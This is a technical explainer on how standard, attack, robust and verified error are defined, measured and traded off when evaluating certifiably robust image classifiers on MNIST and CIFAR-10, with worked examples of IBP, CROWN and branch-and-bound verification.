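# Standard error, verified error and total error in judging certifiably robust classifiers

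## What standard error and verified error count

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as the digits 0 to 9. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which compute a score for every label and return the label with the highest score. Developers judge a classifier by counting its mistakes on a test set, a collection of labelled images not used in training. Two common datasets in this field are MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. Each has 10,000 test images.

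Standard error is the share of unmodified test images that a classifier gets wrong. It can be low even when the classifier has almost no resistance to tampering. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) trained an ordinary MNIST classifier with a standard error of 0.65%. When they let an attacker shift each pixel by up to a fifth of the range from black to white, the error rose to 99.57%.

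The altered images in such an attack are adversarial examples. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, define an adversarial example as an image that is close to the original under some measure of distance and that the classifier gets wrong. The perturbation radius, ε, sets how close the image must be. Papers usually scale pixel values to run from 0 to 1 and let each pixel change independently by up to ε. This measure of distance, the largest change to any one pixel, is called the ℓ∞ norm. A radius of 8/255 allows each pixel (strictly, each colour value of a pixel) to change by up to 8 of the 255 steps between its lowest and highest value.

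Even at the same ε, papers can differ on which changes to an image they allow. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) allows only altered images whose pixel values stay between 0 and 1. *Enhancing Certifiable Robustness via a Deep Model Ensemble* (2019) drops that condition, and notes that keeping it typically lowers verified error on MNIST by 1–2%.

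The obvious way to test a classifier's resistance is to attack it. The usual attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), computes which small pixel changes would most increase the classifier's loss (the penalty that training tries to reduce), takes a step in that direction, moves the image back into the allowed set if it has left, and repeats. A successful attack proves that the classifier can be broken on that image, but a failed one shows very little. Gowal and colleagues give the example of a handwritten eight that survived 200 PGD steps from each of ten random starts, after which an exhaustive search found an allowed change that made the classifier label it a "two".

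Whole defences have failed in the same way. Athalye and colleagues examined nine that the machine-learning conference ICLR had accepted for 2018, none of which claimed a proof. Seven of them worked by spoiling the gradient, the signal that tells PGD which way to step, so PGD missed adversarial examples that still existed. Attacks built to get around this broke six of the seven completely and the other one partially. A defence tested only with attacks may still fail against one that nobody has invented yet, so researchers went looking for proofs. A program called a verifier takes a trained network and one test image and tries to prove that the network will give the correct label under every allowed change to the image. Sometimes it can't find a proof, and the image stays undecided.

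### Four errors on one test set

The test set has N images, and image xᵢ has the correct label yᵢ. F(x) is the label the classifier returns for x, B(x) is the set of all allowed versions of x (including x itself), and A(x) is the altered version of x that a particular attack produces, which always lies in B(x). The sign # means "the number of".

- Standard error = #{i : F(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ} / N
- Attack error = #{i : F(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ or F(A(xᵢ)) ≠ yᵢ} / N
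- Robust error = #{i : F(x′) ≠ yᵢ for at least one x′ in B(xᵢ)} / N
- Verified error = #{i : the verifier has no proof that F(x′) = yᵢ for every x′ in B(xᵢ)} / N

Researchers want to know a classifier's robust error, but computing it exactly takes too long on networks of ordinary size, so they use attack error and verified error as substitutes. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of the field, describes attacks and proofs as approaching the same goal from two sides.

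The four numbers always come in the same order:

standard error ≤ attack error ≤ robust error ≤ verified error

An image that the classifier gets wrong unmodified counts towards attack error by definition. An image that an attack breaks has a misclassified version in B(x), so it counts towards robust error. An image with a misclassified version in B(x) cannot have a valid proof of safety, so it counts towards verified error. This order is guaranteed only if all the errors are measured on the same test images with the same allowed changes, and the verifier never issues a false proof. If a table of results seems to violate the order, one of those conditions probably wasn't met.

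The proof has to show that the label is correct as well as unchanging. *MRCert* (2026), a paper on attacks that cover part of an image with a patch, counts an image towards certified accuracy only if the classifier labels it correctly and the defence certifies it as robust. Without the first condition, a classifier that answered "frog" to everything would have perfect certified accuracy, since no change to an image could alter its answer. Gowal and colleagues point out that on ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes, such a constant classifier has a verified error of 99.9%. Because the label must be correct, every image that counts towards standard error also counts towards verified error, so no verifier can push verified error below standard error.

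Tjeng and colleagues give a real case in which robust error is known exactly. They ran a complete verifier, which settles every image if it has enough time, on a small MNIST network at ε = 0.1. Standard error was 1.89%, and including the images that PGD could break raised it to 4.11%. The best earlier verifier gave a verified error of 5.82%. The complete verifier lowered this to 4.38%, which is the exact robust error. Of the 10,000 images, PGD had therefore failed to break 27 that were breakable, and the earlier verifier had failed to certify 144 that were safe. For another of their MNIST networks, the verifier ran out of time on many images, so robust error could be anywhere between 14.36% and 30.81%.

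Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 test images, and an attack and a verifier both run on all of them.

| What happened to the image | Images | Standard error | Attack error | Robust error | Verified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassified as it stands | 200 | counts | counts | counts | counts |
| Correct as it stands, broken by the attack | 150 | – | counts | counts | counts |
| Correct, attack failed, verifier undecided | 100 | – | – | unknown | counts |
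| Correct and verified | 550 | – | – | – | – |
| Total | 1,000 | 20% | 35% | 35% to 45% | 45% |

Robust error is uncertain only because of the 100 undecided images. If a stronger attack broke 40 of them and a stronger verifier proved the other 60 safe, attack error would rise to 39% and verified error would fall to 39%, so robust error would have to be 39% too. Verified error would fall without any change to the network because it also depends on the verifier. A verified error of 45% therefore does not mean that an adversary can break 45% of inputs.

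The gap between standard and verified error, 25 points here, is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly but with no guarantee that it would still do so under attack. Certified accuracy is 55%, the share of all 1,000 images for which the verifier proved that the label stays correct under attack. It should not be confused with the more flattering 68.75%, which is the proved share of the 800 images that the classifier gets right.

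### Adversarial training and certified training

Ordinary training adjusts a network to reduce its loss on the training images as they stand. Training for robustness aims at the worst-case loss, the highest loss that any allowed change to the image can produce. Computing that exactly is as hard as verification, so researchers train on an estimate, and they have two natural ones. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, set them out in a chain:

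loss on an attacked image ≤ worst-case loss ≤ loss computed from a verifier's bounds

Adversarial training minimises the left-hand side, a lower bound on the worst case, by attacking each training image, usually with PGD, and training the network on the result. Certified training minimises the right-hand side, an upper bound, most often with interval bound propagation (IBP), a verifier that needs little compute and propagates lower and upper limits for every neuron through the network. Only a low upper bound guarantees that the worst case is also low, so a network trained to resist PGD may still fail against another attack.

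Newer methods combine attacks with IBP. MTL-IBP, for example, uses a weighted average of the attack loss and the IBP loss. That average may fall below the true worst-case loss, so by itself it guarantees nothing about the training images. This does not affect the published proofs, because a separate verifier checks the finished network regardless of how it was trained.

Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, a benchmark that runs many training methods under equal conditions, let a reader see what the choice does. These are their CIFAR-10 results at ε = 2/255, turned from accuracies into errors:

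| Training | Standard error | Attack error | Verified error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (PGD) | 11.33% | 27.59% | about 100% |
| Mixed (MTL-IBP) | 21.18% | 32.31% | 35.59% |

The adversarially trained network has the lower standard error and the lower attack error, but its verified error is uninformative. Nearly three quarters of the test images withstood a strong set of attacks, yet the verifier could prove almost none of them robust. The "about 100%" is based on little evidence, because Mao and colleagues tried only the first ten images, allowed 1,000 seconds for each, and got no proof for any. From these measurements we know only that the network's robust error lies between 27.59% and nearly 100%, so we can't conclude that it is fragile. The mixed network's robust error lies between 32.31% and 35.59%, a range narrow enough to act on.

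Papers do not always distinguish the terms "adversarial training" and "certified training". In *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) call their method "certified adversarial training", though it trains on an upper bound and is certified training in the sense used here. A network described only as "adversarially trained" may therefore have been trained either way. Readers can tell which by checking whether the training loss includes a verifier's bound.

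A network with a verified error well below 100% most likely came from certified or mixed training. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) report in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* that all the leading certified methods now combine adversarial training with IBP. Small networks are the exception. Tjeng and colleagues determined that an adversarially trained MNIST network with only 400 hidden units had an exact robust error of 9.74% at ε = 0.1.

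### Converting figures from other papers

Many papers report accuracies where others report errors. The conversion is subtraction from 100%, and most of the work lies in recognising the names.

| Error | Subtract from 100% |
|---|---|
| Standard error | standard, clean, natural or nominal accuracy |
| Attack error | accuracy under PGD or AutoAttack (a suite of strong attacks); empirical robust accuracy; estimated robust accuracy (ERA) |
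| Robust error | exact robust accuracy |
| Verified error | certified accuracy; verified accuracy; verified robust accuracy (VRA) |

*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) uses both "clean" and "natural" accuracy for the same thing. The abbreviations ERA and VRA appear in *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019), which cites a VRA of 21.78% for an earlier CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255. Subtracting this from 100% gives a verified error of 78.22%, the figure Gowal and colleagues quote as the previous best at that radius.

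"Adversarial accuracy" is ambiguous. Tjeng and colleagues use it for the true share of test images that are robust, so its complement is robust error. Mao and colleagues define it in much the same way but compute it by running attacks, so the number in their tables is the complement of attack error. "Robust accuracy" without an adjective is also ambiguous. In such cases the procedure that produced the number determines which quantity it is, since an attack can only yield attack error and an incomplete verifier can only yield verified error.

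Accuracies also reverse the order of the four quantities, with certified accuracy the lowest and standard accuracy the highest. Converting between error and accuracy preserves the size of differences in percentage points, but not relative changes. When Mao and colleagues retuned MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, certified accuracy rose from 63.24% to 64.41%. The change is 1.17 points on either scale, but it is a relative gain of 1.9% in certified accuracy and a relative cut of 3.2% in verified error.

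In statistics, "standard error" means the uncertainty of an estimate. In robustness research, it means a misclassification rate, the counterpart of robust error. *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (2023) plots the two side by side. The invented classifier above has a standard error of 20%, measured on 1,000 images. If those images are a random sample, the statistical standard error of that 20% is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points. On 10,000 images it would be 0.4 points. Zhang and colleagues list standard deviations of their "standard errors", which can confuse readers who don't know that these errors are misclassification rates.

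## Measuring verified error on a trained network

To measure verified error, an evaluator tries to prove each test image safe and counts the images for which the proof fails. Some proofs take almost no time and others take many minutes, so evaluators run the fast tests first and use the slow verifier only on the images those tests leave unsettled.

### The procedure

1. Fix the question. The evaluator chooses the norm, the radius ε, the test set and the scale on which ε applies (raw pixel values from 0 to 1, or values that the network's preprocessing has rescaled), and decides whether altered pixels must stay within the valid range.
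2. Run the network on the unmodified images. Every image it misclassifies is an error and needs no further work.
3. Attack the images that the network classified correctly. Gowal and colleagues use 200 PGD steps from each of ten random starts. Every image that breaks is an error. This step can't change the verified error, because no valid proof exists for a breakable image, but it saves the verifier time and yields the attack error.
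4. Try cheap bounds on the survivors. A cheap verifier computes a lower limit on the margin, which is the score of the correct label minus the score of a wrong one. If the limit is above zero for every wrong label, the image is safe. Kaulen and colleagues run three such verifiers, IBP, CROWN-IBP and CROWN, and move to a more expensive one only when the cheaper one finds no proof.
5. Send the remaining images to a branch-and-bound verifier, with a time limit for each image. Kaulen and colleagues use a program named αβ-CROWN and allow 1,000 seconds.
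6. Count every undecided image as an error.

The invented classifier from the previous section, with its 1,000 test images, might pass through these steps as follows.

| Step | Images entering | Proved safe | Shown to be errors | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified images | 1,000 | – | 200 | 800 |
| Attack | 800 | – | 150 | 650 |
| Cheap bounds | 650 | 450 | – | 200 |
| Branch and bound | 200 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

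Adding the 100 images left at the end to the 350 known errors gives a verified error of 45%. If each of the 100 took the full limit of 1,000 seconds, verifying them one after another would alone take almost 28 hours.

Counting undecided images as errors makes verified error an upper bound on robust error. The gap between the two is at most the share of images that timed out. For a small MNIST network, Gowal and colleagues report that 3 of 10,000 images timed out at ε = 0.1, 18 at ε = 0.2 and 58 at ε = 0.3. The verified error at ε = 0.3 can therefore exceed the robust error by at most 0.58 percentage points.

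### How IBP can miss a robust input

IBP starts from the interval of values that each pixel can take. It then computes, layer by layer, an interval that must contain each unit's value. A typical layer multiplies its inputs by weights W and adds constants b. If the input intervals have midpoints μ and extend by r to either side, the output intervals have midpoints Wμ + b and extend by |W|r to either side, where |W| is W with all minus signs removed. Many layers are followed by a ReLU, which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative values into 0. IBP applies the ReLU to both ends of each interval. The computation takes about as much work as running the network twice.

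In a simple example, a network has a single input x, which an adversary can move anywhere between −1 and 1. Two hidden units both copy the input, so h₁ = h₂ = x. There are two labels, and the margin of the correct one is h₁ − h₂ + 1. The hidden units cancel, so the true margin is 1 whatever the adversary does, and the network is robust on this input.

IBP assigns the interval [−1, 1] to both h₁ and h₂. The midpoint of the margin is 0 − 0 + 1 = 1, and its interval extends by 1 + 1 = 2 to either side, so IBP returns [−1, 3]. A margin of −1 would require h₁ = −1 and h₂ = 1 at the same time. This is impossible because the units move together, but the two separate intervals don't capture that dependence. Since the lower bound is below zero, IBP can't prove that the input is robust, even though it is, and the input stays undecided.

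CROWN verifies this input. It works backwards from the output, expressing the margin in terms of earlier and earlier layers until only the input remains. Here the margin becomes x − x + 1 = 1. If this input were the entire test set, the same network would have a verified error of 100% with IBP and 0% with CROWN. CROWN-IBP is a compromise that uses IBP for the hidden layers and CROWN for the final output.

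Even two programs that both run IBP can compute different verified errors for the same network. Suppose a single hidden unit h = x, with x in [−1, 1], feeds both scores, which are h + 1 for the correct label and h for the other. A program that bounds the scores separately gets [0, 2] and [−1, 1], so its worst-case margin is 0 − 1 = −1 and the proof fails. Gowal and colleagues subtract the scores algebraically before inserting any intervals, which gives a margin of (h + 1) − h = 1, so the proof succeeds.

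### Branch and bound

A ReLU is unstable if its input could be either positive or negative. CROWN has to replace an unstable ReLU's bent graph with one straight line above it and one below, which makes its bounds less accurate.

In a modified example, h₁ = h₂ = max(x, 0) and the margin is h₁ − h₂ + 0.4, so the true margin is always 0.4. IBP returns [−0.6, 1.4], which doesn't prove that the margin is positive. For CROWN, the tightest line above the ReLU is (x + 1)/2, and the line below it that gives the best bound is x/2. These lines give a lower bound on the margin of x/2 − (x + 1)/2 + 0.4 = −0.1, so the input stays undecided even with the best choice of lines.

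Branch and bound splits the problem into cases and bounds each one separately. When x is 0 or more, both hidden units equal x and the margin is x − x + 0.4 = 0.4. When x is 0 or less, both units equal 0 and the margin is again 0.4. The two cases cover every allowed value of x, so together they prove the input safe. If the verifier ran out of time after the first case, the input would remain unproven and count as an error. Verified error therefore depends on the verifier and its time budget as well as the network.

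Real networks have many unstable ReLUs, and each one can double the number of cases, so thirty of them allow over a billion combinations. Bounds that take little compute usually settle large groups of cases at once, but on a hard image the search can still run longer than any practical time limit.

Tjeng and colleagues leave the case-splitting to a solver for mixed-integer programs (MIPs), which are optimisation problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. An unstable ReLU has an input x between l and u and an output y. They describe it with a switch a, which must be 0 or 1, and four conditions:

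y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ x − l(1 − a)

The conditions force y to equal x when a = 1 and 0 when a = 0, so they reproduce the ReLU exactly. If a may take any value between 0 and 1, the problem becomes a linear program, which is much faster to solve but no longer exact. Gowal and colleagues give the exact version ten minutes per image, try the linear one if the time runs out, and count the image as an error if that fails too.

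A stable ReLU needs no switch, so good early bounds on each unit can make a verifier much faster. Tjeng and colleagues measured this effect on a small convolutional MNIST network at ε = 0.1. Their full verifier took 3.52 seconds per image on average and never reached its 1,200-second limit. When they computed the early bounds as if the altered image could lie anywhere in the full pixel range, instead of only within ε of the original, the average rose to 57.96 seconds and 0.47% of the images timed out. Both versions are complete, so with unlimited time they would agree on every image.

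### Adversarially trained networks

Gowal and colleagues ran their MIP procedure on networks from adversarial training as well as on networks that they had trained with IBP. Some of the results, all in per cent, were:

| Dataset and radius | Training | Standard error | Attack error | Verified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Adversarial | 0.59 | 1.34 | 100 (trivial) |
| MNIST, 0.1 | IBP | 1.06 | 2.11 | 2.23 |
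| MNIST, 0.3 | Adversarial | 0.70 | 3.73 | 100 (trivial) |
| MNIST, 0.3 | IBP | 1.66 | 6.12 | 8.05 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Adversarial | 15.54 | 42.01 | 100 (trivial) |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 29.84 | 45.09 | 49.98 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial | 20.33 | 75.95 | 100 (trivial) |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 50.51 | 65.23 | 67.96 |

For the adversarially trained networks, Gowal and colleagues could not get below the trivial bound of 100% within their time limits. The most striking case is the first row, where PGD failed on almost 99% of the images and the verifier still gave no useful bound. A network can therefore be very hard to verify even when attacks rarely succeed against it.

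Size is only part of the reason. Tjeng and colleagues found the exact robust error of the adversarially trained network mentioned in the previous section, which has only 400 hidden units, but they also verified networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs. They attribute this to the large fraction of those ReLUs that were stable within the allowed region, and to the wrong labels that the verifier could rule out early. A network with far fewer ReLUs may be harder to verify if most of them are unstable.

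Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2019) added a training penalty that reduces the number of unstable ReLUs, so that a MIP solver could verify the finished network quickly. Gowal and colleagues report that this method gave a verified error of 19.32% and an attack error of 7.95% on MNIST at ε = 0.3. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the verified error was 79.73% and the attack error was 73.22%. Both verified errors are well below 100%, but the MNIST network's robust error could still lie anywhere in a range of more than 11 points.

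These results are from the early years of the field, and verifiers have become much faster since. The difficulty remains, though. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that Mao and colleagues could not certify, described in the previous section, dates from 2024.

### How far the choice of verifier moves the figure

The next table compares two verified errors for the same network, one from fast bounds alone and one from a complete verifier with a time limit. The IBP rows come from Gowal and colleagues, who used IBP for the fast bounds. The MTL-IBP rows are published results that Kaulen and colleagues collected, with fast bounds from CROWN.

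| Training, dataset and radius | Cheap bounds | Complete verifier | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, MNIST, 0.1 | 2.92% | 2.23% | 0.69 |
| IBP, MNIST, 0.3 | 8.21% | 8.05% | 0.16 |
| IBP, CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 55.88% | 49.98% | 5.90 |
| IBP, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 68.44% | 67.96% | 0.48 |
| MTL-IBP, CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 48.65% | 36.76% | 11.89 |
| MTL-IBP, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 65.36% | 64.56% | 0.80 |

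In four of the six rows, the incomplete verifier comes within a percentage point of the complete one. These networks were trained with IBP bounds in the loss, which made those bounds tight. The gap is larger on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. There, the MTL-IBP and IBP networks are 13 points apart when a complete verifier is used for both, but they would look nearly equal if the CROWN figure for MTL-IBP (48.65%) were compared with the complete-verifier figure for IBP (49.98%).

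A fast verifier can also rank networks in the wrong order. Kaulen and colleagues ranked ten MTL-IBP networks at ε = 2/255 by certified accuracy, first using fast bounds and then using complete verification. The rank correlation was only 0.33, where 1 would mean identical rankings. For twelve such networks at ε = 8/255, it was 0.98. The researchers had selected these networks as the best from a larger search, so these correlations may not hold for a more varied group.

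A related problem arises when the verifier does not suit the way the network was trained. Gowal and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which training on one verifier's bounds produced networks that only that verifier could certify. They used a complete verifier for every method partly for this reason.

An evaluator can combine several verifiers, because one valid proof is enough to certify an input, whichever verifier finds it. Maleki, Sidibomma and colleagues (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, tested this on an MNIST network for which attacks had shown that at most 48% of inputs could be robust. A slow verifier based on semidefinite programming, which computes tight bounds, certified 22% of the inputs in 156 minutes. When a faster linear-programming verifier ran first and the semidefinite verifier handled only the remaining inputs, they certified 36% in 72 minutes. This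 lowered verified error from 78% to 64% on the same network. The gain came from inputs that the semidefinite verifier had left undecided because it often failed to converge. In theory, the linear-programming verifier should have added nothing, because its bounds are looser.

### How far the time limit moves it

Tjeng and colleagues point out that a complete verifier with a time limit behaves like an incomplete one, since it can determine robustness for only some of the images. A longer limit lets it do so for more images, so verified error can only fall or stay the same.

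Kaulen and colleagues cut the time limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image and compared the resulting Pareto fronts, the sets of networks for which neither error can be lowered without raising the other. They report that the final fronts were preserved. Total verification time at ε = 2/255 fell from 1,311 to 208 hours for MTL-IBP, and from 1,585 to 227 hours for SABR, another method that mixes attacks with IBP. They describe the saving as more than tenfold, but their figures give a factor of six to seven. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and larger pictures, they needed 250 seconds per image to get nearly the same fronts, and the total time for MTL-IBP fell only from 208 to 119 hours.

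In their appendix, Kaulen and colleagues say that the shorter limit recovers most of the networks on the front, and that certified accuracy still rises as the limit grows. A limit of 100 seconds is therefore good enough for finding promising networks, but the verified error it gives for each may be somewhat too high. Kaulen and colleagues recommend long limits for the final figures in a paper. A method measured with 1,000 seconds per image has an advantage over one measured with 100, and a reader can't correct for this without running the verifier again.

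A small group of hard images uses most of the computing time. The MTL-IBP figure covers ten networks, so each network took about 131 hours on average, or 47 seconds per image. The 1,103 hours saved by the shorter limit, 84% of the total, were spent on images after their first 100 seconds. The two totals imply that only between 4% and 8% of the images needed more than 100 seconds. Because so few images are affected, shortening the limit greatly reduces computing time but has little effect on the choice of network.

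How much computation a time limit allows also depends on the machine. Tjeng and colleagues allowed 1,200 seconds on eight processor cores with 8 GB of memory. Kaulen and colleagues allowed only 1,000 seconds, but on a modern data-centre GPU, which can do far more computation in that time.

### Sampling uncertainty

On a given test set with a given verifier and limit, verified error is simply a count. It becomes an estimate when someone uses it to predict what would happen on other images of the same kind. Its standard deviation then follows from the calculation that the previous section used for standard error. For a random sample of N images and a verified error of v, it is

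√(v(1 − v) / N)

For v = 36%, the standard deviation is √(0.36 × 0.64 / 10,000), or about 0.5 percentage points, on 10,000 images and about 1.5 points on 1,000. An interval of two standard deviations either way, which covers the true value about 95% of the time, runs from 35% to 37% with 10,000 images and from 33% to 39% with 1,000.

Xiao and colleagues verified their MNIST network at ε = 0.1 on only 1,000 images and found a verified error of 4.40%, with a standard deviation of about 0.65 points. The IBP network of Gowal and colleagues, with a verified error of 2.23%, is clearly better. Another network in the same comparison has a verified error of 3.67%, and its difference from 4.40% could easily be due to chance.

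The formula fails when either none or all of the attempts produce a proof. Mao and colleagues had no proofs in ten attempts, so the formula gives a standard deviation of 0. But if 26% of all images were provable, ten random images would still yield no proof about one time in twenty. Ten failures therefore can't rule out a verified error as low as 74%.

Two networks can be compared more precisely when they are tested on the same images, because only the images on which their results differ affect the comparison. Suppose that on 10,000 images the verifier certifies 300 images for network A but not for B, and 200 for B but not for A. A's verified error is lower by 1 percentage point, and the standard deviation of that difference is about √500 / 10,000, or 0.22 points. If the two verified errors were near 36% and came from separate sets of 10,000 images, the standard deviation would be 0.68 points,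 and the same difference would be weak evidence that A is better.

When verifying 10,000 images takes too much compute, it is better to use a sample only for the verifier. The clean pass and the attack are fast enough to run on the full test set, and the evaluator can then verify a random sample of the images that survive both. Suppose 32% of the 10,000 images are known errors after the attack, and the verifier would fail on 400 of the 6,800 survivors, so the verified error is 36%. A random sample of 1,000 survivors estimates that figure with a standard deviation of about 0.5 percentage points. Running the whole procedure on a random sample of 1,000 test images would give a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, and the verifier would have only about a third fewer images to process.

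Testing on more images reduces only this kind of uncertainty. It doesn't correct for undecided images, which always push the figure upwards, or show how another training run would turn out. Kaulen and colleagues trained each of their chosen configurations three times with different random seeds and found standard deviations of up to 0.5 points. A half-point gap between two particular networks may therefore be real without being evidence that one training method is better than the other.

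### Signs of a bad measurement

Some faults are visible in a paper's description of its experiments, and most of them make a comparison unfair without making either figure false.

- The verifier doesn't match. One method's figure comes from cheap bounds and another's from a complete verifier, or a network trained on one kind of bound has faced only a verifier of another kind. Sometimes cost leaves no choice. On a reduced version of ImageNet, Gowal and colleagues used IBP bounds alone because a complete verifier was too slow, and they state this next to the result.
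- The figure covers only a subset of the test images. The paper should give the number of images and how its authors chose them. The first few hundred images in the file are not necessarily a random sample.
- The radius or the scaling differs. Gowal and colleagues list one competing CIFAR-10 result that used ε = 0.03, which is 7.65/255, in a comparison at 8/255. They left another method out of their main table because its authors had scaled the images differently and so used different values of ε. Scaling errors can be large. Many networks divide each pixel value by the standard deviation of the dataset. If that is 0.25, a radius of 2/255 on the original scale becomes 8/255 on the new one. An evaluator who applies 2/255 after the division is really testing 0.5/255, and the verified error will look much too good.
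- The time limit is missing. A complete verifier with an unstated limit could have had ten seconds per image or an hour. The reader needs the limit, the hardware and the number of images that timed out. If the paper gives the attack error as well, the gap between it and the verified error shows the most that a better verifier could still gain.

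## Why lowering one error tends to raise the other

A better verifier can lower a network's verified error only as far as its robust error. Reducing verified error further requires training the network differently. Most certified training methods now minimise a mixture of two losses, and their relative weight strongly affects both standard and verified error.

### Mixed losses and their weights

One early mixture combines the loss on the unmodified image with the verified loss, which comes from a verifier's bounds:

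(1 − κ) × clean loss + κ × verified loss

Setting κ = 0 gives ordinary training, which produces a low standard error and almost no robustness. At κ = 1, training uses only the bounds, so the network is easy to verify but makes many more mistakes on unmodified images. Gowal and colleagues raise κ gradually from 0 to 0.5 during training while increasing the radius from 0. Zhang and colleagues use the same formula for CROWN-IBP training, with a second weight that shifts the verified loss from CROWN-IBP bounds to plain IBP bounds.

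MTL-IBP replaces the clean loss with the loss on an attacked image:

(1 − α) × attack loss + α × verified loss

MTL-IBP is adversarial training at α = 0, which produces hard-to-verify networks, and pure IBP training at α = 1. De Palma and colleagues measured the effect of the adversarial attack by training networks on CIFAR-10 with and without it. At ε = 2/255, training with a PGD attack gave a standard error of 19.89% and a verified error of 36.76%. When they used the unmodified image instead and raised α to compensate, standard error fell to 18.78% but verified error rose to 63.91%. At ε = 8/255, the same change moved each error by only about two percentage points.

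De Palma and colleagues call a loss "expressive" if a single parameter takes it smoothly from the attack loss to the verified loss. They built two other expressive losses besides MTL-IBP. CC-IBP averages margins instead of losses, combining the margin on the attacked image with IBP's lower bound on the margin and computing one loss from the result. Exp-IBP multiplies the attack loss, raised to the power 1 − α, by the verified loss, raised to the power α.

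With two labels, the usual loss for a margin m is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ). Suppose the margin on the attacked image is 2 and IBP's lower bound is −4.

| α | MTL-IBP | CC-IBP | Exp-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.127 | 0.127 | 0.127 |
| 0.01 | 0.166 | 0.134 | 0.131 |
| 0.5 | 2.07 | 1.31 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 4.02 | 4.02 | 4.02 |

In MTL-IBP, even a weight of 0.01 on the verified loss makes it about a quarter of the total here, because the verified loss is over thirty times the attack loss. The same α also has a different effect in MTL-IBP, CC-IBP and Exp-IBP. De Palma and colleagues set it to 0.004, 0.01 and 0.095 respectively for their main CIFAR-10 results at ε = 2/255.

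SABR, which Müller and colleagues introduced, computes IBP bounds over only part of the allowed set. It attacks the image, places a small box around the attacked point, and shifts the box inwards if it would stick out of the allowed set. The box extends λε to either side of its centre. At λ = 0 it shrinks to the attacked point, which gives adversarial training, and at λ = 1 it covers the whole allowed set, which gives IBP training.

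In the first example network in the previous section, where h₁ = h₂ = x and the margin is h₁ − h₂ + 1, IBP's lower bound over the whole allowed set was −1. With λ = 0.4, each unit's interval extends by 0.4 to either side, so the lower bound rises to 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 and the loss is much smaller. As with MTL-IBP, a low loss does not guarantee robustness, because the box may leave out the worst allowed change.

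### How loose bounds cost accuracy

A verified loss can be high because the network is vulnerable to attack or because it is robust in a way that the bounds can't prove. Training lowers the loss in both cases, and in the second it changes a network that was already robust.

Suppose a network must tell cats from dogs using two inputs. The first, s, is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. The second, u, carries no information. An attacker can change each input by up to 0.5. Two hidden units compute h₁ = u + s and h₂ = u, and the score for "cat" minus the score for "dog" is w(h₁ − h₂), which equals ws. Training adjusts only the weight w.

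For a cat, the smallest true margin is 0.5w, so the network is robust for every positive w, and CROWN can prove it. IBP bounds the hidden units separately. Its interval for h₁ extends 1 to either side and its interval for h₂ extends 0.5, so its lower bound on the margin is w − 1.5w = −0.5w. Increasing w therefore lowers the attack loss, ln(1 + e^(−0.5w)), but raises the verified loss, ln(1 + e^(0.5w)).

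When α is below 0.5, the MTL-IBP loss is smallest at w = 2 ln((1 − α)/α), which is 9.2 at α = 0.01 and 4.4 at α = 0.1. Standard error and verified error are then both 0%, given a verifier as good as CROWN. When α is 0.5 or more, the loss is smallest at w = 0, where cats and dogs get the same score. If ties go to "cat" and half the images are dogs, both errors are then 50%.

If training could also change the hidden units, it could remove u from both of them, which in this example would make IBP's bound exact without worsening the fit. In a real network, training must find such an arrangement for thousands of units at once, and the arrangements that IBP bounds well may exclude those that fit the images best. Some of the network's capacity is then used to keep intervals narrow instead of to tell labels apart. This is usually called over-regularisation, and Melis and colleagues, citing earlier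 work, connect it with worse trade-offs between standard and certified accuracy.

Tighter bounds often make training worse, although they seem the obvious remedy. Melis and colleagues cite Jovanović and colleagues' explanation that tighter relaxations make the loss less continuous and harder to minimise. Most current methods therefore keep IBP and reduce its weight.

### Changing the weight

De Palma and colleagues trained CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP networks over a range of α, the weight on the verified loss, and tested them on the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Standard accuracy fell steadily as α rose. Accuracy verified with IBP generally rose, with exceptions for MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP at ε = 8/255. In some settings, accuracy under attacks and under a complete verifier rose at first and then fell, so raising α past that peak worsened both standard and verified error.

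A complete verifier makes this possible because it can verify images even when IBP's bounds are loose. For the MTL-IBP network with α = 0.004 at ε = 2/255, IBP verifies no images, so verified error is 100%. Branch and bound lowers it to 36.76%. Raising α would help IBP verify more images, but branch and bound can already verify many of them, and accuracy would still fall. At ε = 8/255, branch and bound is less effective, and the best trade-offs are at a much larger α, around 0.5.

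De Palma and colleagues later retrained some settings on the full training set and verified them on the full test set. For SABR, α is the box size λ.

| Loss and radius | α | Standard error | Verified error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-IBP, 2/255 | 0.003 | 18.07% | 38.88% |
| CC-IBP, 2/255 | 0.01 | 20.05% | 36.30% |
| SABR, 2/255 | 0.003 | 18.52% | 39.99% |
| SABR, 2/255 | 0.01 | 20.31% | 36.67% |
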